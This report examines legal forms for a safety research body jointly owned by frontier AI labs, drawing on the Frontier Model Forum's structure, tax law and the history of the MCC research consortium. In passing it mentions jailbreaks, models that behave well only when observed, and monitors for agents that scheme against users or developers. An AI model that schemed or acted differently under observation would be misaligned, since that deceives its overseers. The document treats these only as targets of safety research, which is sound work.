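# Legal forms for a safety research body jointly owned by frontier AI labs

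## What would a jointly owned safety research body be, and what does its legal form decide?

A jointly owned safety research body is an organisation that several frontier AI labs set up, fund and govern together to research how to measure and reduce the dangers of AI models. Frontier labs are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They compete hard for customers and staff, but they have some reason to study these dangers together, because a danger that one lab finds in its own model may well exist in the others' models too. "Owned" is a loose term here, because although a company has owners, a nonprofit association has members who own no part of it, and a body that a government creates may have neither owners nor members.

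In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. Companies can cooperate in this way without setting up a new organization, but if they want a shared laboratory with its own staff, computers and confidential material, they have to choose a legal form for it.

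### What the labs might do together

Possible joint activities vary a good deal in how much organisation they need. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven: testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses to one another, exchanging safety methods and measurements, pooling computing power, building models for safety experiments, adopting common technical standards, and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold.

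Labs can test models with very little shared structure. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's models and published what they found. The exercise required no common staff or budget, but it covered only models that were already public, which Felstead counts as a shortfall. Paying outside researchers takes somewhat more structure, since someone has to hold the money and choose the grants. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit to which the large US labs belong, supports independent research in this way. A shared laboratory needs the most structure, because it must hire people, rent or buy computers for years ahead, and perhaps keep copies of models that their developers have not released.

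Setting standards is different from doing research because a standard prescribes what developers should do. For example, if an experiment showed that a common test fails to detect models that behave well only under observation, a standard might require or urge every developer to run a better test before release. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly hope to launch by early 2027, would be a standards body. It would cover pre-release testing, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

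A standards body and a research body need different things. Two labs can do useful research together even if every other developer ignores them, but a standard that only two developers follow doesn't change what the rest of the industry does. A standards body needs broad membership, fair voting and some means of enforcement, and it can often manage with committees and a small staff. A research body needs money, computing power, good scientists and access to models. One organisation could try to do both jobs, and good standards depend on good research. Still, a well-run standards body is poor evidence that rivals will staff a common laboratory properly, and the founders of a productive laboratory have given no evidence that they would accept binding rules.

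### What incorporation adds to a contract

Incorporating an organisation gives it legal personality, which means that the law treats it as distinct from the people or firms behind it. It can own property, employ staff, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name, and it continues to exist when a founder leaves. An incorporated shared laboratory can therefore lease computers itself, hold the copyright in its software, and sign a confidentiality agreement with each AI lab that lends it a model.

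Incorporation usually brings limited liability, which means that the owners or members risk what they have put in or promised to put in, but are not otherwise liable for the organisation's debts. If the research body signs a five-year lease on computers and runs out of money in the third year, the lessor can claim against the body's assets but ordinarily not against the labs that founded it. However, a lab that guaranteed the lease must honour its guarantee, and a lab whose own negligence caused an injury remains liable for it. Courts also occasionally hold owners liable for a company's debts when they have treated it as an empty shell.

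An incorporated body may have shareholders or members. Shares in a company normally carry votes, a claim to dividends, and a claim to whatever remains when the company closes, and shareholders can often sell them. A member of a nonprofit typically has a vote and a duty to pay dues, but receives no dividend and has nothing to sell. American law also uses "members" for the owners of a limited liability company, a flexible form of business company that is popular for joint ventures. Those members hold units with a claim on profit, so economically they are much closer to shareholders.

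A contract between labs does not create a separate legal entity. Sampson (2004), in *The Cost of Misaligned Governance in R&D Alliances*, uses the term "pooling contract" for an agreement under which firms combine their capabilities without forming one, and gives examples from the electronics industry. When the chip firms Ramtron and Fujitsu developed a memory technology together, each managed the work at its own site. In another agreement, Ramtron and the Japanese firm ULVAC arranged to own their new inventions in equal, undivided shares. Under such contracts, the partners own all the equipment and patents and employ all the staff, individually or in common, because there is no third entity to do so. A contract also doesn't shield the labs from liability. If they ran a business together for profit, American law could treat them as an ordinary partnership, whatever they called themselves,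 and each lab would then be liable for all the partnership's debts. Collaboration agreements often disclaim any partnership for this reason.

### Five things that the form settles

The choice of form gives a starting answer to five questions.

- **Who owns the results and any surplus?** Surplus may be small in safety research, but results include software, data and trained models, and whoever owns them can usually decide whether to publish, license or withhold them.
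- **Who controls decisions?** The form determines who appoints the board and which choices the board cannot make alone.
- **Who must pay?** A founder's duty may end with its first contribution, or continue for as long as it remains a member, or rest on a statute that it cannot escape by resigning.
- **Who is liable** when the body cannot pay its debts or causes harm?
- **Who may join?** This matters especially in AI, where a lab that hardly anyone had heard of three years ago can become a leading developer.

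These answers are mostly defaults, and founders can change many of them in a shareholders' agreement or in bylaws, the internal rules of an organisation. A nonprofit with weighted votes and long funding commitments can resemble a company. But founders cannot remove every limit this way. A nonprofit cannot pay dividends, and no private agreement can require a lab that never signed it to pay.

### Three families of form

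A jointly owned subsidiary, which economists call an equity joint venture, is a company in which two or more parent firms hold shares or units. The company owns its results unless the parents agree otherwise, and it can pay any profit to them. The parents appoint the board, often in proportion to their stakes, and they owe only the money they have promised. A newcomer has to buy shares from an existing owner or persuade the owners to issue new ones, so the founders can keep a rival out. Day-to-day management is usually at least partly independent of the parents, and Sampson treats this as the main difference between this form and a contract. A manager on the venture's own payroll has more reason to put the joint project ahead of any one parent's plans.

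An industry association is a nonprofit with members but no shareholders. In the United States it is usually a 501(c)(6) body, named after the tax code section that covers business leagues, and its purpose is to advance the common interests of an industry. Members pay dues and elect a board under the bylaws, which also set who qualifies for membership. They can generally resign, which ends their future dues. Labs could instead found a 501(c)(3) body, which must serve a charitable, scientific or educational purpose for the public and may not operate for the private benefit of the firms that fund it. Either kind could do research, but neither would give the labs a stake they could sell, and the 501(c)(3) form would also restrict how far they could reserve the results for themselves.

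A chartered body is an organisation that a national or regional government creates or gives powers to, by statute or another official act. The legislature can settle all five questions as it chooses in the founding law. It can give the labs seats on the board or none, open the results to everyone, and impose a levy, a compulsory payment set by a formula such as a percentage of sales. Only this family of legal forms can bind a developer that would rather stay out. However, the labs cannot amend or dissolve the body by themselves, and they have to wait for a government to act. The family also includes self-regulatory organisations, private industry bodies whose rules bind their members under the supervision of a government agency, though they normally write and enforce rules and do little research.

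### Why share ownership at all?

If a contract is cheaper and quicker, the labs need a reason to found a company. One reason, which economists have offered since the 1980s, is that research is hard to specify in advance. A contract can require the delivery of a thousand chips, but it can hardly require the discovery of a reliable way to detect deception in a model. Partners also cannot easily judge effort from results, since good teams often fail. Each firm is therefore tempted to free ride, benefiting from the shared work while contributing little or nothing, or to take its partners' knowledge for its own use. Oxley and Sampson (2004), in *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, credit Gary Pisano's 1989 work with the argument that shared ownership reduces both temptations. A firm that owns part of the venture loses some of its own investment when the venture does badly,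 and the owners must disclose more to one another, which makes cheating easier to notice.

Oxley (1997) adds the joint board, which lets partners together settle matters the contract did not foresee. *A transaction costs theory of equity joint ventures* (Hennart, 1988) explains why firms would share a company when one of them might buy the necessary assets instead. In a "scale" venture, the asset is too large for any one parent to own efficiently. A very expensive computing cluster reserved for safety experiments might qualify. In a "link" venture, each parent holds something the others cannot readily buy on a market, such as know-how that a firm can reuse at little cost, and acquiring the whole firm would be too burdensome to manage. A laboratory that combined one lab's methods for reading models' internal workings with another's experience of testing models would be closer to this type.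 Rival labs are very unlikely to buy one another for the sake of safety research, so labs that do not share such assets will usually have to do without them.

A joint venture costs far more to negotiate, set up and administer than a contract, and a board that must reach consensus decides slowly. Sampson describes one joint venture agreement under which neither parent had to perform a task unless a committee of both had approved it unanimously. Such a veto protects each owner, but it also lets each owner block a project that might embarrass it, which is a danger when the body studies its owners' products.

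Sampson tried to measure these costs in 464 research alliances that telecommunications equipment firms and their partners began between 1991 and 1993. Sampson first estimated which features of an alliance, such as the number of partners and the breadth of the technology, led firms to choose a joint venture over a contract. Sampson used those features as signs of how hard the alliance was to govern by contract, then compared the firms' later patenting under suitable and unsuitable forms. Firms gained on average 138% more from an alliance whose form suited its difficulty. Needless bureaucracy reduced the gains more than a contract that left too much room for cheating. Sampson concludes that a contract is more efficient in all but the most extreme cases.

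Safety research among rival AI labs has some of the marks of an extreme case, since the work is novel, hard to specify and likely to involve several partners. But much of the worry in commercial alliances is about valuable results leaking, and labs may want safety results to spread. Patents are also a poor measure of success in safety research, where the most useful product may be an unpatented test or a published warning. The study gives labs a reason to start with contracts where they are enough, as they were for the 2025 tests of public models. It is less useful for joint research on unreleased models over many years, where the secrets at risk are the models and the methods used to train them.

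Rivalry between the labs is a further difficulty, and shared ownership may not solve it. Oxley and Sampson argue that even a joint venture may not protect secrets well enough for direct competitors to share freely. In their sample of alliances in electronics and telecommunications equipment, competitors were more likely to limit their joint work to research and leave out manufacturing and marketing. That is mildly encouraging for a safety laboratory, which would have nothing to sell. But they add that some leakage is probably unavoidable in any research alliance, including hints about a partner's plans and about which of its people are worth hiring away. Frontier labs pay enormous sums for a small number of researchers, so a lab takes a serious risk if it sends its best scientist to work beside competitors' staff for a year.

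Owning a share in the company also does not determine whom a parent sends. The parent alone loses a strong researcher's work on its own projects, but it shares the benefit with the other parents, so it may prefer to send someone it can spare. Agreements can help a little. Sampson cites a joint venture between the disk-drive supplier Read Rite and Sumitomo Metal Industries. Staff whom Sumitomo sent became employees of the venture, and Sumitomo promised not to recall them without the consent of both the employee and the venture's president. That clause kept people in place once they had arrived, but Sumitomo still chose whom to send. A laboratory that recruits its own scientists avoids much of this problem. It would still need access to the parents' models, which they would have to provide only if they had separately agreed to do so.

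## What form does the Frontier Model Forum have, and what does that form allow?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, is the closest thing frontier labs have to a shared safety body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six firms were still its members in June 2026, according to its executive director's testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum writes guidance, passes warnings between its members and pays outside scientists, but its documents describe no laboratory of its own. Its record is therefore good evidence of how rival labs coordinate through an association, but only indirect evidence of how they would do research through one.

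### Members, board and fees

The Forum is a Delaware corporation with 501(c)(6) status. According to its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the website Siviq reproduces, it had one class of voting members, and each member appointed one director. Google therefore had the same vote as Anthropic, a much smaller company. No board decision needed the members' separate approval, so each firm exercised its formal influence through its one director.

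Most of the Frontier Model Forum's directors work on policy. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists a board that includes Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs. Microsoft's board member is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's works as a director in its cloud business. This board suits a body that writes guidance and talks to governments. A laboratory's board would have to judge research plans and the people proposing them, so it would need scientists, or at least a scientific committee it trusted.

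According to the Forum's tax return, its directors each gave it an average of one hour a week in its first year. The return counts four of the five voting directors as "independent", but on this form the word means roughly that the Forum itself did not pay them, not that they were independent of the labs. The fifth was apparently Meserole, whom the Forum employed.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record of safety, and intend to contribute. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. This definition admits firms somewhat behind the leaders and lets newcomers qualify quickly. The safety criterion leaves more to judgement. A 2024 version of the Forum's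 *Membership* page required firms to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, show that their safety reviews could delay or suspend a release, and support outside research. It also required them to promise funding for at least three years. An association can thus ask for more than one year's dues at a time, although how far it could enforce the promise would depend on the contract.

The Forum had operating revenue of only $2 million in the financial year to June 2024 and $3 million in the next. Nearly all of the first year's revenue came from dues. The Forum has not published its fee, but both totals would be consistent with four firms paying $500,000 each in the first year and six in the second. It spent just over $1 million in the first year, about a fifth of it on lawyers. At the end of that year it had about $1 million in assets, mostly cash and money owed to it, and reported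 no land, buildings or equipment. A budget of this size can support a small expert staff, but it would cover little of the cost of a laboratory that had to rent large computers and compete with OpenAI and Google for researchers.

### Paying for research without doing it

The Forum's own work is mostly bringing specialists together and writing up what they agree on. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as computer security, outside assessments of models, and whether a model's written reasoning can reveal what it is doing. Much of this is closer to standard-setting than to research. For example, a May 2025 brief described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Such a consensus is useful, but it doesn't produce new experimental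 results, and developers don't have to follow it.

Outside scientists do the experiments, with grants from the roughly $12 million AI Safety Fund. The Forum's four founding firms set up the fund in late 2023 with their own money and donations from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second gave more than $5.2 million to 11, whom the Forum selected from over 100 proposals, according to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One of the 11, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme against their users or developers. The two rounds have used most of the fund, and the Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that remove urgent obstacles to further research.

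SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, used a grant from the fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure how well a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments with viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Building the test didn't require any lab to send staff to a competitor or lend anyone an unreleased model. A grant isn't enough for research that requires unreleased models, because the scientist still needs the consent of each lab that owns one.

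Part of the Meridian Institute first administered the Forum's AI Safety Fund. An earlier version of the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page described this administrator as independent, and the Forum's first tax return accordingly shows no grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. This let the fund continue but put its grants under a board of lab employees. A scientist whose tests embarrass one of the six firms may now have to ask those firms' association for the next grant. There is no evidence that this has distorted any award, but a larger research body would need to protect its scientists from the same pressure.

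### A separate agreement to share information

The labs' most confidential cooperation through the Forum rests on a contract they signed in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden.
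- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them, with information about who is making the attempts and how.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

All the member firms signed, and at first only members could take part. Meserole calls the arrangement a voluntary "side agreement". Joining the association had not committed the firms to disclose anything, so they needed a further contract to define what they could exchange and to protect it. The Forum had a mandate to set up such a channel when it launched, but getting the signatures took 20 months, much longer than founding the association. About a year of that went to work with the firms' experts and lawyers. A jointly owned company would face the same negotiation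 over what rivals could tell one another.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 the members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests that could serve either legitimate science or an attack. This is the closest the Forum has come to joint research on confidential material. The update is the Forum's own account and gives no count of the warnings firms exchanged or the changes they made in response, so it shows that the channel works but not how much difference it makes. The Forum intends to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership, and Meserole has asked Congress for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows firms to share.

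The channel is also not an accident-reporting system. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats information-sharing, incident reporting and incident response as separate tools, and warns that a single mechanism for all three may be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. A laboratory could learn a lot from warnings passed through the channel, but it would need a separate agreement to use them in experiments.

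### What research a 501(c)(6) body may do

The labs could ask the Forum, or a new association like it, to run a laboratory. US law would not forbid this, but the conditions for tax exemption make it difficult. A 501(c)(6) body may not be organised for profit, and none of its net earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual.

The Treasury regulation *Business leagues, chambers of commerce, real estate boards, and boards of trade* (eCFR) adds three requirements. The members must have a common business interest. The association's activities must be aimed at improving conditions in a whole line of business, not at performing "particular services for individual persons" ("persons" legally includes companies). The association's purpose may not be to run a kind of business ordinarily run for profit, even if it operates as a cooperative and only covers its costs.

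For research, the most important question is who receives the results. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, considered this in *Rev. Rul. 69-106* (1969), a revenue ruling, which is a published opinion on how the law applies to a particular set of facts. The ruling concerned a group of manufacturers that paid dues for research that a committee of members selected. Although any firm in the industry could join on equal terms and the organisation did no work for any single member, the IRS refused the exemption because firms that had not joined could not get the results.

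In *Rev. Rul. 69-632* (1969), by contrast, the IRS accepted an association as a 501(c)(6) body. The association hired universities and research institutes for projects that its members' technical experts had chosen. It published the results and licensed any patents royalty-free to every applicant that met its quality standards. The AI Safety Fund works in much the same way when its grantees publish.

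The Forum's members-only exchange of warnings is unlikely to endanger its exemption, although it may look like the arrangement that failed. Passing on a warning about an attack is not obviously research, and the Forum also publishes a good deal of guidance for everyone. A laboratory that reserved all its findings for six members would be in a much weaker position.

A shared laboratory could probably fit inside a 501(c)(6) body if it studied problems common to all developers and gave its results to the industry. For example, it would serve the whole line of business if its scientists developed and published a method for telling whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. If they instead tested OpenAI's next model for OpenAI, they would be performing a particular service for one company. Renting out a computing cluster to members, even at cost, would conflict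 with the rule against ordinary business. A small amount of such work would not necessarily end the exemption, though the association could owe tax on the income from it.

Neither 1969 ruling deals with findings that are dangerous to share. The IRS requires an exempt research association to make its results available to the whole industry, though not to the public. But the AI industry includes firms with poor security and firms in rival countries, so a laboratory that found a reliable way to extract weapons advice from models could not responsibly share the method with every developer. It might share only the defence, but its founders would be wise to ask the IRS whether that is enough before hiring anyone.

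The same rule also makes it harder to raise money, because each firm has less reason to pay if the association must give its research to firms that paid nothing. Sharing safety research this way is partly a virtue, since most labs gain when their competitors' models are less dangerous, but asking six firms for hundreds of millions of dollars on those terms is still awkward. The association could give up its tax exemption and remain a nonprofit that pays corporate tax on its surplus. A laboratory that spends nearly everything it receives might owe little, so the exemption alone shouldn't decide the choice of legal form.

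### What a 501(c)(3) body would change

*26 CFR § 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the detailed rules for a 501(c)(3) scientific body. Scientific research counts as being in the public interest if the organisation makes the results available to everyone without discrimination, does the work for a government, or directs it toward benefiting the public, which includes research done to obtain and publish scientific information. A body doesn't qualify if it will do research only for its creators, unless those creators are also 501(c)(3) bodies. It also doesn't qualify if it keeps more than an insubstantial part of its patents, copyrights or processes and does not make them available to the public.

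The association that the IRS accepted under section 501(c)(6) in 1969 did not qualify under section 501(c)(3), even though it published its work. Its members had chosen projects to find new uses for their products and sell more of them, so the IRS held that the research mainly served private interests. AI labs would have a better case, because research into whether a model might help someone build a weapon protects people who will never buy the model. But safer models are easier to sell, and a board of lab employees that picked every project would invite the same objection. Putting independent directors and outside scientists on the committee that chooses projects would help. American industry groups have obtained 501(c)(3) status for research corporations that they set up, so having commercial founders does not by itself disqualify an organization.

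The kind of work also matters, because the regulation's definition of scientific research excludes the ordinary testing or inspection of products that accompanies commercial operations. Inventing a new test for deception would be research, while running an established set of tests before each release might not be. "Testing for public safety" is a separate exempt purpose, and the regulation's example is checking whether electrical products are safe. A body that certified AI models might try that route, though its work would then be closer to that of a standards body, and donors cannot claim a charitable deduction for gifts to an organisation that exists only for such testing.

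Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 76-296* (1976) concerned a scientific organisation that did research under contract for companies. A sponsor could own the resulting patents, and the organisation could delay publication for a patent application, but it then had to publish substantially all the useful information reasonably promptly. When it withheld results to protect a sponsor's business secret, the IRS treated the project as an unrelated business.

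A safety laboratory would want to withhold some results because they were too dangerous to publish, and others to protect business secrets. Nemesys Insights, an AI Safety Fund grantee, has built about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models would help someone misuse bacteria, and is withholding the dataset until a review of the danger of publishing it is complete. The 1976 ruling was about business secrets, so a laboratory could fairly argue that it doesn't apply to a delay that protects the public. But experiments on an unreleased model could reveal how its owner trained it, and the owner would want to keep that from competitors. The IRS rejected this sort of secrecy. A 501(c)(3) body could do some of this work as an unrelated business, as long as that work wasn't its primary purpose. A laboratory that existed mainly to study secret models for their owners should choose another form.

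A 501(c)(3) body's assets also have to stay in public use. When the body closes, the federal regulation *26 CFR § 1.501(c)(3)–1* (2012) requires its assets to go to another exempt purpose or to a government, not to members or shareholders. A lab that donated an expensive computing cluster could not take it back if the project failed.

Donors to a 501(c)(3) body can generally deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, within limits. Dues to a 501(c)(6) body don't count as charity, but firms can usually deduct them as a business expense, so the difference may mean little to Google. It matters more to philanthropists, and private foundations find it much simpler to fund a 501(c)(3) body. For the labs, a tax credit for research may be worth more than either deduction. Under the tax code, a firm can count 75% of what it pays a qualifying research consortium toward the credit, compared with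 65% for ordinary contract research. If the work meets the code's definition of qualified research, a firm that pays $10 million can count $7.5 million instead of $6.5 million. The consortium may be a 501(c)(3) or a 501(c)(6) body, but it must exist primarily to conduct scientific research, which the Forum would have trouble showing as it stands.

### Why labs might choose an association, and why they might not

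The association form let the labs start quickly. The Forum had an executive director and a first publication within three months of its launch, and its first year cost about as much as employing a handful of senior AI researchers. Amazon and Meta could join ten months after the launch without anyone having to value or sell shares, which is useful in a field with so many newcomers. The Forum is small because its members chose to keep it small, not because of its legal form, since some American trade associations have budgets of hundreds of millions of dollars.

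The case against the form is strongest for expensive, long-term research. Members of an association have no stake that would lose value if the work went badly, so the form lacks one of the main attractions of shared ownership. The Forum has no computers or models of its own to fall back on if a member loses interest. Its directors work for and answer to the firms whose products a laboratory would study. An association could, however, add independent directors to its board and, with enough funding, buy equipment and hire scientists. Rivals will sometimes pay for a laboratory, as American computer and chip firms did through MCC and SEMATECH, the consortia they founded in the 1980s. The Forum's members have not yet asked it to run one.

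## How did MCC work as a company owned by its members?

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a research company in Austin, Texas, that American computer and chip makers founded in 1982 and owned through shares. The IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a summary of a 1994 history by David Gibson and Everett Rogers, describes MCC as the first for-profit research consortium in the United States. Unlike the Frontier Model Forum, MCC had its own laboratory and a staff of hundreds. It did not set standards, so its history is evidence only about research bodies.

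William Norris, the founder of the computer maker Control Data, proposed MCC as a response to Japanese competition. American firms held 42% of a $92 billion world computer market in early 1983, according to Time's *A U.S. high-tech combine*, and Japan had announced a "fifth-generation" computer that would imitate human reasoning. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* recounts that Norris needed this threat to recruit partners because the firms were very reluctant to share information with each other. Ten joined at first, including Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices.

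Bobby Inman, a retired admiral and former deputy director of the CIA, became MCC's first chief executive on 21 January 1983, according to Texas State University's *Bobby Ray Inman*. That May, MCC chose Austin over 56 other cities, after the University of Texas offered to rent it a new building worth about $20 million for $1 a year.

By early 1985 MCC had 20 owners, among them Boeing, Kodak, Honeywell and 3M. IBM and AT&T stayed out, apparently because they did so much of their own research that they had little to gain from anyone else's. A safety laboratory could have the same problem if the leading AI developer thought it had more to teach its rivals than to learn from them.

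### Shares, programmes and licences

Each owner made a single payment for its shares. *People to Watch* (Bivens, 1985), a newspaper report from that February, put the price at $150,000 to $500,000, depending on when the firm had joined. Texas Monthly later reported that every founder paid $500,000, and that the price then rose briefly to $1 million and fell to $250,000 by the mid-1990s. Bivens wrote much closer to the event, so the founders may well have paid less than $500,000.

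Each shareholder appointed one director to MCC's board, and MCC's chief executive chaired it, according to Cassiman (1998), in *The Organization of Research Corporations and Researcher Ability*. A firm that paid for all of MCC's research therefore had as many directors as a firm that paid for a small part of it. A second board, made up of the owners' technical staff, advised on proposals and monitored the work.

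Buying shares did not pay for any research, or give a firm the right to use it. The founders considered 19 possible research programmes and kept the four that attracted most support. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1985), in *New Roles for Universities in Information Technology R&D*, gives their planned lengths:

| Programme | Planned length |
|---|---|
| Packaging and connecting chips | 6 years |
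| Tools for writing software | 7 to 8 years |
| Computer-aided design of complex chips | 8 years |
| Advanced computer architecture, including artificial intelligence | 10 years |

Each owner had to fund at least one programme and could see the results only of those it funded. Taking part cost up to $1 million a year, and firms had to commit the money for three to ten years. Bivens does not say whether the $1 million covered one programme or all of them. It presumably covered one, because 20 firms paying $1 million each would have raised only $20 million, and MCC planned to spend $65 million on its programmes in 1986.

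The firms that had funded a programme received exclusive licences to its technology for three years, after which MCC could license it to anyone. The firms were responsible for turning the technology into products, and they continued to compete with one another to sell them.

Eleven of MCC's owners, for example, paid for its packaging programme. The Los Angeles Times' *Goals, Current Status of MCC's Programs* reported that by late 1986 they had received blueprints for a better way of attaching chips to a flexible tape. The other owners had no claim to the blueprints, although they also held shares in MCC.

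This arrangement made it easier to recruit members, since no firm had to pay for research it didn't want. But it also divided the owners into overlapping groups with different interests, and no programme needed the support of all of them. For safety research, the exclusive licences would be a serious drawback. If five labs funded a programme on detecting deception in models and a sixth did not, MCC's rules could leave the sixth without the method for three years, even if its models were the most deceptive. A tax-exempt association would have trouble offering such licences, which makes them one of the few benefits that labs could get only from a company, but a safety laboratory has little use for them.

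### Who did the research

The founders wanted about three-quarters of the professional staff to be researchers from the member companies, who would spend several years in Austin and then take what they had learned back to their employers.

The owners sent far fewer people than that. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they supplied 40% of MCC's early professional staff. Bivens similarly reported that outsiders made up about 60% of the 188 researchers and six of the seven project directors. The owners' share may have fallen further by 1986. Gibson and Rogers, quoted by Cassiman, write that about 65% of the scientists that year came from other companies and 20% from universities and government laboratories, which leaves about 15% for the owners.

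Inman blamed the owners' reluctance to part with good people. A firm tends to send "who's available, not who's best", he told Bivens, and some firms had "undoubtedly" offered their best researchers money not to go. MCC had its own payroll, so he was able to reject many of the people the firms put forward and hire elsewhere.

The outsiders seem to have been good. They came for the money, the equipment and the freedom to follow their own ideas. According to Cassiman, nine in ten researchers who visited Austin and received an offer accepted it, and in MCC's first five years only 3% of research staff left annually, compared with about 10% at a typical American company. A safety laboratory could probably recruit the same way, although it would be competing with the labs that own it for many of the same people.

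### Results that the owners did not use

Hiring outsiders solved one problem but made it harder to transfer MCC's technology to its owners. The founders had expected staff to bring the technology back when they returned to the owner companies, but now few staff had an owner company to return to. MCC sent written reports instead, but Inman found that people weren't reading them. Those who did were often junior employees with no influence over products. Gibson told Texas Monthly about one who could not get travel money for a two-day visit from Dallas, about 200 miles away, although his firm had paid millions to join MCC.

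Some of the owners' researchers also had reason to dislike MCC. Laszlo Belady, who ran its software programme, recalled that firms often sent a researcher to review the work when they should have sent a development engineer. The researcher saw MCC as a competitor for his budget. NCR, which made computers and cash registers, did better by regularly sending visiting scientists to look for technology it could use.

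Werner (1994) adds in *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* that the researchers' own interests often determined a project's goals, and that MCC considered the potential users of the results too late. Jerry Werner had run technology transfer for the chip-design programme, so he knew the difficulty first-hand but also had some reason to stress it. The owners were partly to blame here too. They competed with one another, and Werner told Texas Monthly that they were afraid to describe their problems to MCC in detail in case a rival found out.

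The chip-design programme suffered most. From 1985 to 1988 MCC wrote about 70% of its design software in LISP, a language popular in artificial intelligence research, but none of the owners adopted it. Meanwhile, a new industry began selling chip-design software, and MCC's tools became redundant.

AI labs could run into many of the same problems. If a shared laboratory developed a better test for dangerous capabilities, the teams that train and release models would still have to build it into their work, often under pressure to ship. Someone in each lab would need the time and authority to make that happen. The laboratory would also need to know in detail how the labs' models fail, and the labs might be as guarded about that as the computer firms were about their technical problems.

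### Shorter projects and departing owners

Inman left after about four years, as he had planned. At almost the same time, in January 1987, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Lockheed, Unisys and Allied-Signal would leave at the end of that year. The three-year minimum commitment may have delayed such departures but could not prevent them.

By then much of the original reason for MCC had gone. Japan's fifth-generation project no longer looked like a threat. Computers were getting smaller, and several of the founders had invested heavily in mainframes, large computers shared by many users. When their sales fell, these firms looked for savings. Gibson said it was probably easier to cut MCC's funding than to lay off a colleague.

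Inman's successor, Grant Dove, came from the chip maker Texas Instruments and sympathised with the owners' impatience. The member firms moved responsibility for MCC from top management to the heads of product divisions, in the hope that they would make more use of the research. The division heads asked for results within one to three years and weighed each payment to MCC against research they could do themselves. Staff turnover at MCC rose to 20%.

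Dove also looked for money elsewhere. In 1988 MCC began letting firms that held no shares take part in its research. Until then these "associates" had paid $25,000 a year for limited information about MCC's work. MCC also started bidding for government contracts. Even so, Werner wrote in 1994 that the 20 or so shareholders, not the much larger group of members, still ran the company.

Craig Fields, who took over in 1990, treated each programme as a separate business and ended some long-running projects. Staff turnover reached 30% that year. When the owners declined to develop a technology further, Fields encouraged the researchers to start their own companies, which Dove had allowed reluctantly. The first spin-off, Evolutionary Technologies, sold software for moving data between databases and made $3.5 million in its first full year of sales. MCC could earn licence fees from such companies,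 and its owners could get early access to their products. But many researchers began to plan their projects with a spin-off in mind, and some owners felt neglected.

In 1992 Fields set up a subsidiary, MCC Ventures, to bring inventions to market, including some from outside. Its first outside partner was RTB Technology, a small firm with a method for stacking chips. A competitor, Staktek, sued both RTB and MCC, arguing that RTB was using Staktek's trade secrets. Nobody accused MCC's staff of taking part, but the jury held MCC liable because of its joint enterprise with RTB. In 1994 it awarded Staktek and its founder $26.75 million. MCC's general counsel had warned that such a judgment would bankrupt the company. The two sides settled for an undisclosed sum. If MCC had gone bankrupt, limited liability would ordinarily have protected the owners' other assets, but they would have lost their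 laboratory over a dispute unrelated to its research.

MCC's annual revenue fell from a peak of about $70 million to about $40 million, almost 40% of which came from government. Private funding in 1994 was less than half its peak of over $60 million. Fields resigned that March. His successor, John McRary, closed MCC Ventures and wanted to go back to borrowing staff from the owners, which was working well at SEMATECH, the chip industry's other consortium in Austin. MCC's board still voted to dissolve the company in 2000.

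### How much of this came from the legal form?

MCC's programmes all had the same board and the same rules on shares and licences, but some did much better than others. The hardware work was by far the most productive. Barry Whalen, who had spent 20 years at the engineering firm TRW, led it from 1984 to 1989, and his group made clear improvements to the packaging and wiring of chips. The chip-design programme was close to a failure. Since both had the same legal form, the difference must have come mostly from the choice of problems and the people in charge.

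The gap between researchers and product teams also exists inside single companies, though distance and rivalry made it worse at MCC. An association with a laboratory in Austin would have had much the same trouble. The legal form did not cause the decline in mainframes, but it did let the owners respond by cutting MCC's budget.

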